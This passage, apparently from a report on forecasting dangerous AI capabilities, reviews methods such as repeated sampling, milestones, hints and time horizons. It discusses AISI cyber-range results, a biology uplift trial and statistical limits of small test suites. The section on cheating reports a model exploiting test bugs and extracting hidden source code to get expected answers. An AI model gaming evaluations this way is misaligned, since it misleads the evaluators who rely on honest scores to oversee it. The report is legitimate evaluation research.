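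All these forecasts except the APPS one, which nobody could check, concern models that already existed. Resolving the dispute requires researchers to register forecasts before anyone tests the model, by publishing them in a form they can't later change. They would choose hazardous-capability suites on which current models score at or near zero, and state the smooth measure, the formula and the expected pass/fail score with a range. This would stop them from trying several metrics or samples of text and reporting the one that happened to fit.

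It would help to register two forecasts of the pass/fail score for each suite, one before training and one after the developer has measured the finished model's loss but before the pass/fail test. The first would show how much warning a developer could get, and the second would test the conversion from loss to score on its own. If only the second forecast succeeded, the scoring explanation could still be right, but the developer would have had little warning. If both failed repeatedly, even with well-chosen measures and enough items, it would be hard to maintain that smooth progress makes these gains predictable.

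A single success or failure would prove little, so the exercise would have to cover many suites and several models. It would also need a simple forecast for comparison, such as always predicting zero. If the next model still scores zero on nine suites out of ten, that forecast will be right 90% of the time but miss every new hazard. A useful method would have to identify the tenth suite in advance without raising false alarms about most of the others.

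## Whether progress can be measured before the first success

Forecasters cannot extrapolate from a series of zero scores, so researchers have looked for other evidence of how close a model is to succeeding. They have run far more attempts, tested parts of a task separately, given models hints, and examined a model's internal workings during training.

### Repeating an item until the model solves it

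The most direct approach is to keep trying. In PassUntil, the method that Hu and colleagues use to estimate small success probabilities, a program marks each attempt as soon as the model finishes it, and sampling stops once $r$ attempts have passed. If that took $K$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{success probability} \approx \frac{r}{K}$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and capped the number of attempts, typically at 100,000. Easy items finish quickly under this rule, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones.

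Stopping after one or two successes makes the estimate very rough. Suppose a model's true success rate on an item is 0.1%. Its first success has a 5% chance of coming within about 50 attempts and a 5% chance of taking about 3,000 or more. With $r=1$, the estimates in those two cases would be about 2% and 0.03%. The estimate is also too high on average, because an early lucky success raises it far more than a late one lowers it. Over many items with a true rate of 0.1%, $r/K$ would average about 0.7% for $r=1$ and 0.2% for $r=2$. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

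Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They tested them on short programming exercises, questions about dates, and a task of naming films from emoji, which was a well-known example of an emergent ability. The method could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero. On these three tasks, the rates rose steadily with model size and roughly followed

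$$\text{success probability} = \exp\left(-c\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to a larger model.

The researchers used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the score of the largest model in the series. For the programming exercises, they predicted 5.990% to within 0.003 percentage points, with a forecast of 5.987%. Some of that accuracy was luck, since in the other series of models the same method predicted 4.40% on the programming exercises when the true figure was 4.28%, and it overestimated the score on the film task by 19%. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to predict its score.

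The forecast used loss as well as sampling. Where the smaller models had too few successes on an item, the researchers predicted the loss on a reference answer and converted it into a success probability, using the relationship they had seen on easier items. For the hardest items, the method therefore still depended on this conversion, which has proved unreliable elsewhere. A simpler forecast from the average success rates, without the loss, was about 9% too high.

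PassUntil also needs tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, because lucky guesses can hide the small improvements the method is meant to find.

### Curves that still accelerate

Finer resolution doesn't always produce a curve that a forecaster can extend. Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five, success rose faster with model size than under the usual law, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 attempts, so part of the curve was missing.

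To define acceleration, they plot

$$F(N) = \log\left(-\log(\text{success probability})\right)$$

against $\log N$. A straight line means that the usual law holds. If the line bends downwards, the success probability is growing faster than the law predicts, and a forecast from small models will be too low. None of this requires a jump. The five curves were smooth, but someone who had measured the early part accurately could still have been caught out by the later part.

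Needing to get several steps right doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the usual law, the whole task either follows the law or falls behind it. The steps that improve fastest drive the early gains, and after that the slowest step limits success on the whole task. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each offer a different way to solve the item. If a circuit that starts badly but improves quickly overtakes the others, the success rate speeds up.

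A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the usual law did. But that curve has more adjustable constants, so it would probably have fitted better even if the circuits don't exist. Hu and colleagues call their own test of the idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions. The evidence for the acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence that two circuits explain it.

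### The cost of one success in a thousand

Thousands of attempts are affordable when each one is a short answer. At 500 tokens per answer, 100,000 attempts use 50 million tokens. In AISI's simulated network attacks, by contrast, an agent can use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt, which costs about $3,000 to $5,000 at list prices (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*).

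At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the first success would take 1,000 attempts on average and cost $3 million to $5 million. The estimate from that one success would be as rough as the ones above. Waiting for ten successes would reduce the typical error to about 30%, but would take around 10,000 attempts and cost $30 million to $50 million for one item and one model. Attempts that end early cost less, and a developer can run its own model for less than the list price, but even a tenfold saving would leave the method too expensive for routine use on long attacks.

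### Starting partway through the task

Splitting a task into parts is much cheaper. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed a method for tasks that an agent never completes in ordinary testing. Testers divide the task into milestones that have to come in a fixed order. They start the agent at each milestone as though it had already passed the earlier ones, usually by giving it a human-written solution to that point. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is then

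$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate at milestone $i$.

If a task has three milestones of equal length and an agent has a 10% chance of passing each, it would complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. With 100 attempts at each milestone, a tester would see about ten successes at each and could estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about two. Those 300 short attempts cost roughly the same as 100 full ones, so testing on the AISI range would cost between $300,000 and $500,000 instead of millions of dollars.

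The saving depends on the agent passing every milestone at least occasionally, but Phuong and colleagues also used the method when it didn't. In the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put the upper bound on the chance of completing the task at less than 1 in 2,700. It would have taken about 10,000 failed attempts at the whole task to support a similar bound.

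Forty failures can support such a low figure only because the method multiplies the milestone probabilities together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an agent could make after release before the same forty failures no longer showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone.

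The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If it has to start over after every failure, the record covers at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the record covers only ten attempts.

Forty failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. An agent with that rate would pass four milestones in a row only about once in 16,600 tries. But if it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total and has nearly a 1% chance of getting them within ten attempts. An intruder who still has access to a network after a failed step is closer to the second case, so a low upper bound on the success rate of one uninterrupted attempt may offer little reassurance about a persistent attacker.

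Both calculations assume that the agent does no better at any milestone in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone tests can't check this assumption. It fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts. The calculations also assume that no route to the goal skips a milestone.

### Checking the milestone estimates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on tasks that models could already do, where they could compare its estimates with actual success rates. They gave GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program and following clues through a series of folders. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. They started the later milestones from the agent's own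 successful attempts at the earlier ones.

The actual success rate fell within the method's estimated range on all but one of the ten tasks when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right result at every milestone in order. When any attempt with a correct final answer counted, which is closer to what matters in practice, the actual rate was above the range on seven of the ten tasks.

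| Task | Milestone estimate | Top of the estimated range | Actual success rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Following clues through folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Debugging a program | 36% | 45% | 40% |

The estimates were too low because agents reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps have a natural order, which should have suited the method. They expect larger errors on complex tasks that can be solved in many ways. For example, an agent could fix several faults in a large program in almost any order.

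The program-modifying task had the lowest success rate, so it was the most like a hazardous item that models rarely solve. Its actual success rate was ten times the top of the estimated range. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only three successes in 100 attempts, but the underestimate is worrying because a safety tester who treats the milestone figure as an upper bound could conclude that a model is much less capable than it is.

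### Measuring how much expert help the model needs

If an agent can't pass a milestone, there is no success rate to multiply. For this case, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, which the testers rank by the probability the model gives them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action likely to make progress. If that action is number $i$ on the list, the method counts the help as

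$$\log_2\left(i(i+1)\right)\ \text{bits}$$

A bit is a unit of information, and each extra bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded unaided. Picking the first action counts as 1 bit, and picking the third counts as about 3.6. Adding up the bits for the whole task gives

$$P = 2^{-\text{total bits}}$$

The expert-help method is flawed because it counts 1 bit even for a perfect action. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task with eight milestones, in which the model submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%. That is about what the method would give if the expert had picked the first action every time, for a total of eight bits.

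The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little correlation with the actual success rates. A better conversion formula could not fully fix this, because adding easy steps to the end of a simple task barely changes the chance of success, but each step adds at least a bit to the total. A simple task can therefore end up with the same total as a very hard one.

Bits may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task. If one model needs 30 bits of help and its successor needs 12, the successor is probably closer to succeeding, even if neither figure gives a reliable probability of success. The evidence for this use is thin, because Højmark and colleagues ran the expert method only three times per task and didn't test whether it could track progress from one model to the next. Experts may also choose different actions, and checking many possible actions at every step takes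 a lot of their time.

### What hints reveal about unsolved items

Hints give the model a fixed amount of help in place of the expert's choices. Van Adrichem and colleagues made easier versions of benchmarks with known solutions by revealing part of each solution. One method shows the beginning of the solution, and another shows all of it with some words hidden. They removed the final answers so that models couldn't copy them. A third method adds the predictions of a stronger "teacher" model to those of the model under test before choosing each token.

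They tried this on Delphi, a family of open models ranging from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, scores on the maths problems in GSM8K stayed close to zero until models had about a tenth of the largest model's training compute. When they showed half the words of the solution, a model with less than a ten-thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The hints revealed differences between models that the original test could barely separate.

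To forecast an ordinary score, the researchers fitted one curve to model scale $C$ and the amount of help $H$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\ B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the letters other than $C$ and $H$ are constants they estimated from the data. $F$ allows for a flat stretch before scores begin to rise. The formula treats extra help and extra scale as interchangeable at a fixed rate. They fitted it to small models at many levels of help, then set $H$ to zero and $C$ to the size of a larger model.

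The method predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using a teacher model and only Delphi models with at most a thousandth of the largest one's compute. Fitting a curve to those smaller Delphi models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints from the solutions reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

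The 21-point error is partly due to the simple curve predicting poorly when it is fitted only to zeros. In one case it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, so always guessing zero would have been far more accurate. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, which is better than both.

The researchers' choice of cases is a bigger concern for hazard testing. They left out any family in which every model scored zero, since predicting another zero would have been trivial. Every forecast in the main comparison was therefore for a family in which models did begin to succeed. A safety tester doesn't know in advance whether that will happen, and the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm about a family in which models never improve.

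The results also depended on training several copies of most Delphi models with different seeds. With only one copy at each scale, the average error of the teacher-based forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Developers rarely train a frontier model more than once, so their errors would probably be closer to 10.2 points.

Hints can also help rank weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME, a maths competition, and established their true order from 4,096 attempts at each problem. One hinted attempt per problem recovered this order about as well as five ordinary attempts. Ranking the models by their loss on the reference solution was less accurate than either method. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, ranking seven weak models by this loss was slightly worse than ordering them at random.

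The same experiment showed that "closer to success" can mean more than one thing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' ranking by average success rate was almost unrelated to their ranking by how many questions they solved at least once in 50 attempts. One model may solve a few questions fairly often, while another solves many questions, but each one very rarely. The second model could be more worrying for hazardous tasks, because an attacker can try again.

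A good score with hints can also reflect skill at using hints. Delphi models with less than a tenth of the largest model's compute scored no more than 12% even after seeing the whole solution except the answer, so their low scores partly reflected difficulty in following the solution. The researchers tested only maths and exam questions. They suggest giving agents part of a successful attempt and letting them finish the task, much as Yu and colleagues did with coding agents, but the researchers didn't try this on safety tests.

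### Warning signs inside the model

All of these methods rely on a model's output. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside very small transformers for earlier signs of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, a model with this skill predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Previous research had found that models first develop an attention head that focuses on the token just before the current one, and that induction builds on this head.

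Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings and different seeds. The models acquired the skill after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, in almost the same order as they had formed the earlier component (rank correlation 0.977). The component's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the time it took to acquire the skill. Training loss predicted the order just as well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

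The models' copying also improved slightly before the skill appeared, but this gradual change had almost no correlation with the timing (−0.03). In these runs, as in Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, a tester who watched only behaviour could have seen a partial-credit score rise without being able to predict when the skill would appear.

Howe designed a second artificial language in which the earlier component was useful even without induction, and trained ten models that could not acquire the skill. The component formed in all ten, so the internal signal gave a false alarm every time. Requiring both the component and some early copying removed the false alarms, and in ten models that could learn the skill, this combined signal predicted the order of emergence perfectly. Behaviour therefore helped confirm the alarm in this language, even though it had given no information about timing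 in the first set of runs.

The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the warning. Howe replaced the fixed warning time with a ratio: the skill appears about 1.19 times as far into training as the first signal. He fixed this rule before running a new test, and the resulting range covered all five models.

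This is a single-author preprint about one simple skill, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The models in the main experiment acquired the skill at similar times, so a guess at the middle of the range would never have been off by more than about 13%. Howe also checked public checkpoints from three families of larger language models and found that the component appeared before the skill in each, but he couldn't use them to test whether the signal predicts differences between individual runs. He doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Most dangerous abilities have no known internal precursor, and a developer couldn't look for one until researchers had worked out how the ability develops.

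### Choosing a method for an item no model has solved

Each method needs different information about the task and makes a different assumption about the steps the model is missing.

| Method | What the tester needs | Assumption about the missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Cheap attempts and a reliable way to mark them | The model can already do them all in one attempt, but rarely |
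| Milestones | The steps in order and a starting point for each | There is no other route, and the model does no better when it reaches a step by itself |
| Expert help | An expert who can recognize useful actions | Useful actions are already among the model's suggestions |
| Hints | A complete solution | Improvement with help carries over to performance without it |
| Internal precursors | Access to the model during training and knowledge of how the skill forms | They depend on a component that forms first |

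When people know how to do the task, hints and milestones are the most practical choices. A tester could use them to find the step where the model fails, then test that step repeatedly. If that step takes a twentieth as long as the whole attack, 1,000 attempts at it would cost about as much as 50 full ones, or $150,000 to $250,000 at the prices above. That is expensive but affordable for a test that decides how a company releases a model. The tester should treat the result as a low estimate, because the model may find a route that avoids the step.

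If nobody has a solution, there is nothing to turn into hints, and any list of milestones is a guess. Expert help is possible only if the expert can recognize progress towards a solution that nobody has seen. Repeated sampling still works if a success would be obvious, as when an agent takes control of a test computer. But 100,000 failures look the same whether the model is missing one step or all of them, and a model missing only one step may need very little further training to succeed.

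## Whether hazardous tasks behave like all-or-nothing tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from arithmetic, exam questions and puzzles, and a cyber attack or a biology experiment may not behave the same way. Testers have now published enough results to check this for a few hazardous tasks. For a simulated network attack, they report both a pass/fail score and the number of steps completed, which allows much the same comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues made with GPT-3's arithmetic.

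### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it, including the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, which also had 10 attempts. A tester who counted only finished attacks would have seen the success rate jump from zero to 30%.

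The average number of steps completed rose more gradually than the completion rate. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of the attack, and Mythos Preview averaged 22, just over two-thirds. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which stalled at around step 11. The three Claude models therefore averaged roughly 11, 16 and 22 steps, while their completion rates were 0%, 0% and 30%.

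The scoring explanation predicts this pattern, and the step count would have given some warning. When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a tester could have extended the trend and guessed that the next model would average a little over 20 steps. But the tester would not have known whether that model would finish half its attempts or none.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better than the first. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections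 on ordinary computer systems. Its score of zero therefore gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best completion rates so far were 6 and 7 out of 10.

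### Equal steps or a few hard ones

Suppose that every step is equally hard, so that a model passes each one with probability $p$, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Under this equal-step model, the chance of finishing the attack is $p^{32}$, as in the argument about exact match. The average number of steps it completes is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would complete about 15 steps on average and finish the whole task in 19% of attempts. At 98%, it would average 23 steps and finish the task in 52% of attempts.

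To average 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, a model would need to succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time. It should then finish about two attempts in ten. Opus 4.6 finished none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The table shows the same comparison for other models. In the last row, the average of 28.5 steps and the two best completion rates are assumed to belong to the same pair of US models, because the assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't name them.

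| Model | Average steps | Attempts finished | Finished, if steps were equal | Average steps in failed attempts | Steps in failed attempts, if steps were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2.5 of 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 4.6 of 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Two strongest US models | 28.5 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 22 | 15 |

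Every model in the table finished less often than the equal-step model predicts. Together they finished 17 of 50 attempts, compared with a prediction of about 25, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance alone.

The reason seems to be that the models found the early steps easier and got stuck in the middle or later part of the attack. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its 10 attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If every step were equally hard, many attempts would have ended early and the failures would have averaged only 13.

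GLM-5.2 had a similar problem. It reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. The trade publication TechInformed describes the steps as checkpoints on a largely sequential path, so a model that can't get past one may never show what it could do on later ones. AISI cautions that the cause can't be determined from the stall alone. The model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

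These two causes have different implications for forecasting. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 31 steps but only a 1% chance of passing step 17. It would complete about 15 steps on average, the same as a model with a 95% chance at every step, but it would finish less than 1% of its attempts instead of 19%. If its successor learned the missing skill and passed step 17 as reliably as the others, the completion rate would rise to about 72%. Partial-credit scores would have shown little sign of this rise beforehand, because raising the chance at step 17 from 0.01% to 1% hardly changes the average.

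Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, also suggest that some steps are much harder than others. The test gives credit for each of several increasingly serious outcomes. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious outcome. UK AISI and CAISI report that the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall score is therefore useful for comparing it with GLM-5.2, but much less useful for predicting how soon its successors would produce complete attacks.

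The equal-step model also wrongly assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. In AISI's test, a model can try again until it runs out of tokens. Models were still making progress near the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised their scores. The limit therefore acts as a cutoff, so a model that needs 120 million tokens to finish fails just as one that needs a billion does.

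Testers may be able to afford more attempts than the previous section's figures imply. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues gave $3,000 to $5,000 for the same number of tokens. At $85 each, a hundred attempts would cost $8,500, a small sum for a government institute, and would reveal success rates of a few percent that ten attempts usually miss.

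A real attack could be closer to all-or-nothing than this test. The simulated network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a well-defended network, one detected mistake might get the attacker removed before it could retry the step. AISI and CAISI conclude only that a model that finishes the test can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given access.

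### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a real laboratory to test whether language models help with laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

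Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The trial showed no benefit from the models, but so few people succeeded in either group that it had little chance of detecting one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey.

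The trial shows a floor effect in people's results rather than models'. If access to language models had doubled the odds of success, about nine people in the group with access would have finished, and the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The results are compatible with that group having a completion rate anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

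As in the network attack, some steps were much harder than others. About 62% of participants succeeded at growing cells, but only nine of those 95 people went on to complete the other two tasks. The language models were least useful for the assembly task, where people needed the most help. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for it, although they gave workable instructions for growing cells.

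Because the main result was uninformative, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks, including an introductory exercise in measuring liquids. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that access lowered the success rate, to 2.62. They put the chance that access doesn't help at about one in seven.

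I would treat the 1.4 figure as a reason to run a larger trial, not as proof that the models helped. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing that completion rates were low. The analysis also combines easy and hard tasks, and the clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. That benefit doesn't show that the models helped with assembling DNA, where far more people failed.

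The benefit also does not necessarily multiply across tasks. If an AI model raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The same statistical model estimated a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The language-model group led on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because the same people moved from one step to the next. A group that starts with a lead will tend to keep it. Step counts would still be a sensible measure for trials of newer models.

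The trial tested only one generation of models, from mid-2025, so it can't show whether this kind of help arrives suddenly, but its results suggest how a sudden jump could appear. If the two hard tasks were equally difficult, about 31% of the people who reached each one completed it. If advice from a later model raised both figures to 70%, the share of people completing the whole sequence would rise from 6% to 30%. In a second trial, useful help would then seem to have arrived all at once, even if it had improved gradually over several untested releases.

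### Turning pass/fail tasks into a continuous scale

The network attack and the laboratory sequence each produce one pass/fail result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead uses more than a hundred tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays human experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model attempts each task six times, and each attempt passes or fails.

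METR combines the results into a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. When $t=h$, the chance is 50%. A stronger model passes some longer tasks, which increases $h$, so the scale can change by small amounts even though every mark is a 0 or a 1.

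The slope determines how quickly success on a long task should rise. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. Suppose that it is exactly 16 hours and that the model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is 3 hours. The slope is then about 0.57, and a task with a 5% chance of success would improve as follows if the horizon kept doubling:

| Doublings of the time horizon | Chance of success |
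|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 34% |

AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, four doublings would take about 17 months. This rise is gradual enough that a developer that tested each new model with enough attempts should anticipate it. The rise could be even slower, because the 50% horizon of 16 hours is only a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon were the same, four doublings would raise the chance of success from 5% to only 21%.

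But the curve describes the average over many tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results only on the rest.

Much of the curve's gentle slope therefore comes from differences between tasks. One task may go from almost certain failure to almost certain success within a single release while another of the same length doesn't change for a year, and averaging them produces a smooth rise. Six attempts can't establish certainty, since a model with a 90% chance of passing would pass all six about half the time. The average may be the right measure for someone worried about attacks in general, but it is much less reassuring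 for someone worried about one particular attack.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon can be measured only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is why Mythos Preview's figure is only a lower bound. This is the reverse of a floor effect, since models of different ability can all pass nearly every task, and their scores then no longer show which is more capable.

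AISI has the same problem with its own time horizons for cybersecurity. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI keeps the limit low partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

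The shortage of long tasks makes it harder to tell whether the recent gains in hacking were sudden. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

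I think this is better evidence of an unusually fast gain than the first finished network attacks, because the time horizon doesn't depend on a model completing one particular task. Scoring alone doesn't explain why these models beat the trend. But their scores were so close to the top of the scale that the size of the gain is very uncertain, and two models are too few to establish whether the pace of progress has changed. The forecasts also rest on only a few earlier models, although AISI's February estimate was between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out.

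### When the model cheats

A pass/fail mark also depends on whether cheating counts as a pass. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

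METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, only because the same attempts were marked differently. At 4.2 months per doubling, that difference equals over a year and a half of progress. With the slope from the earlier example, the model would have about a 26% chance of completing a 40-hour task on the lowest estimate and at least an 83% chance on the highest.

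None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR's standard method counts the attempt as a failure. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals.

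How testers should treat cheating also depends on the hazard. Stolen answers are misleading in a test of whether a model can do software research, but if the test is of whether it can break into computer systems, an unexpected break-in to the test itself may be evidence of that ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the institute reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published scores. Testers should keep a record of attempts that involved cheating even when they don't count towards the score, because a change in the marking rule between two releases could otherwise look like a sudden gain or hide a real one.

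### Which hazardous tasks will look abrupt

Progress on a hazardous task will look most abrupt when success requires a long chain of steps, most of the difficulty lies in one or two of them, and those steps cannot be bypassed. Models can then improve at every other step for several releases without completing the task once. If a model learns the missing skill all at once, completed attacks may rise suddenly even on a test with thousands of attempts.

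An agent that can retry a failed step doesn't need to be very reliable, so it may begin to finish tasks earlier than the equal-step model predicts. But retries use tokens, and a fixed token limit can make the gains abrupt again. If several models would need slightly more tokens than the limit allows, a modest gain in efficiency would move them all from failure to success. Testers can check for this by giving a few attempts a much larger budget.

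Gains should look more gradual when a hazard consists of many different tasks, such as when an attacker can choose among thousands of companies. An attacker with one well-defended target, or a beginner trying to complete one laboratory procedure, has no such choice. For these hazards, a smooth time horizon could be quite accurate and still be little help in predicting when the first success will come.

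## How much a small test suite can show

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Another ten attempts might well have produced one success or five. A tester therefore has to estimate how much of a gain could be due to chance before asking whether it was sudden.

### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose that a model has a success probability of $p$ on a task and makes $n$ independent attempts. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, and the share of successes typically misses $p$ by about one standard error:

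$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of $p=0.3$ and $n=10$ attempts, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many attempts, because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

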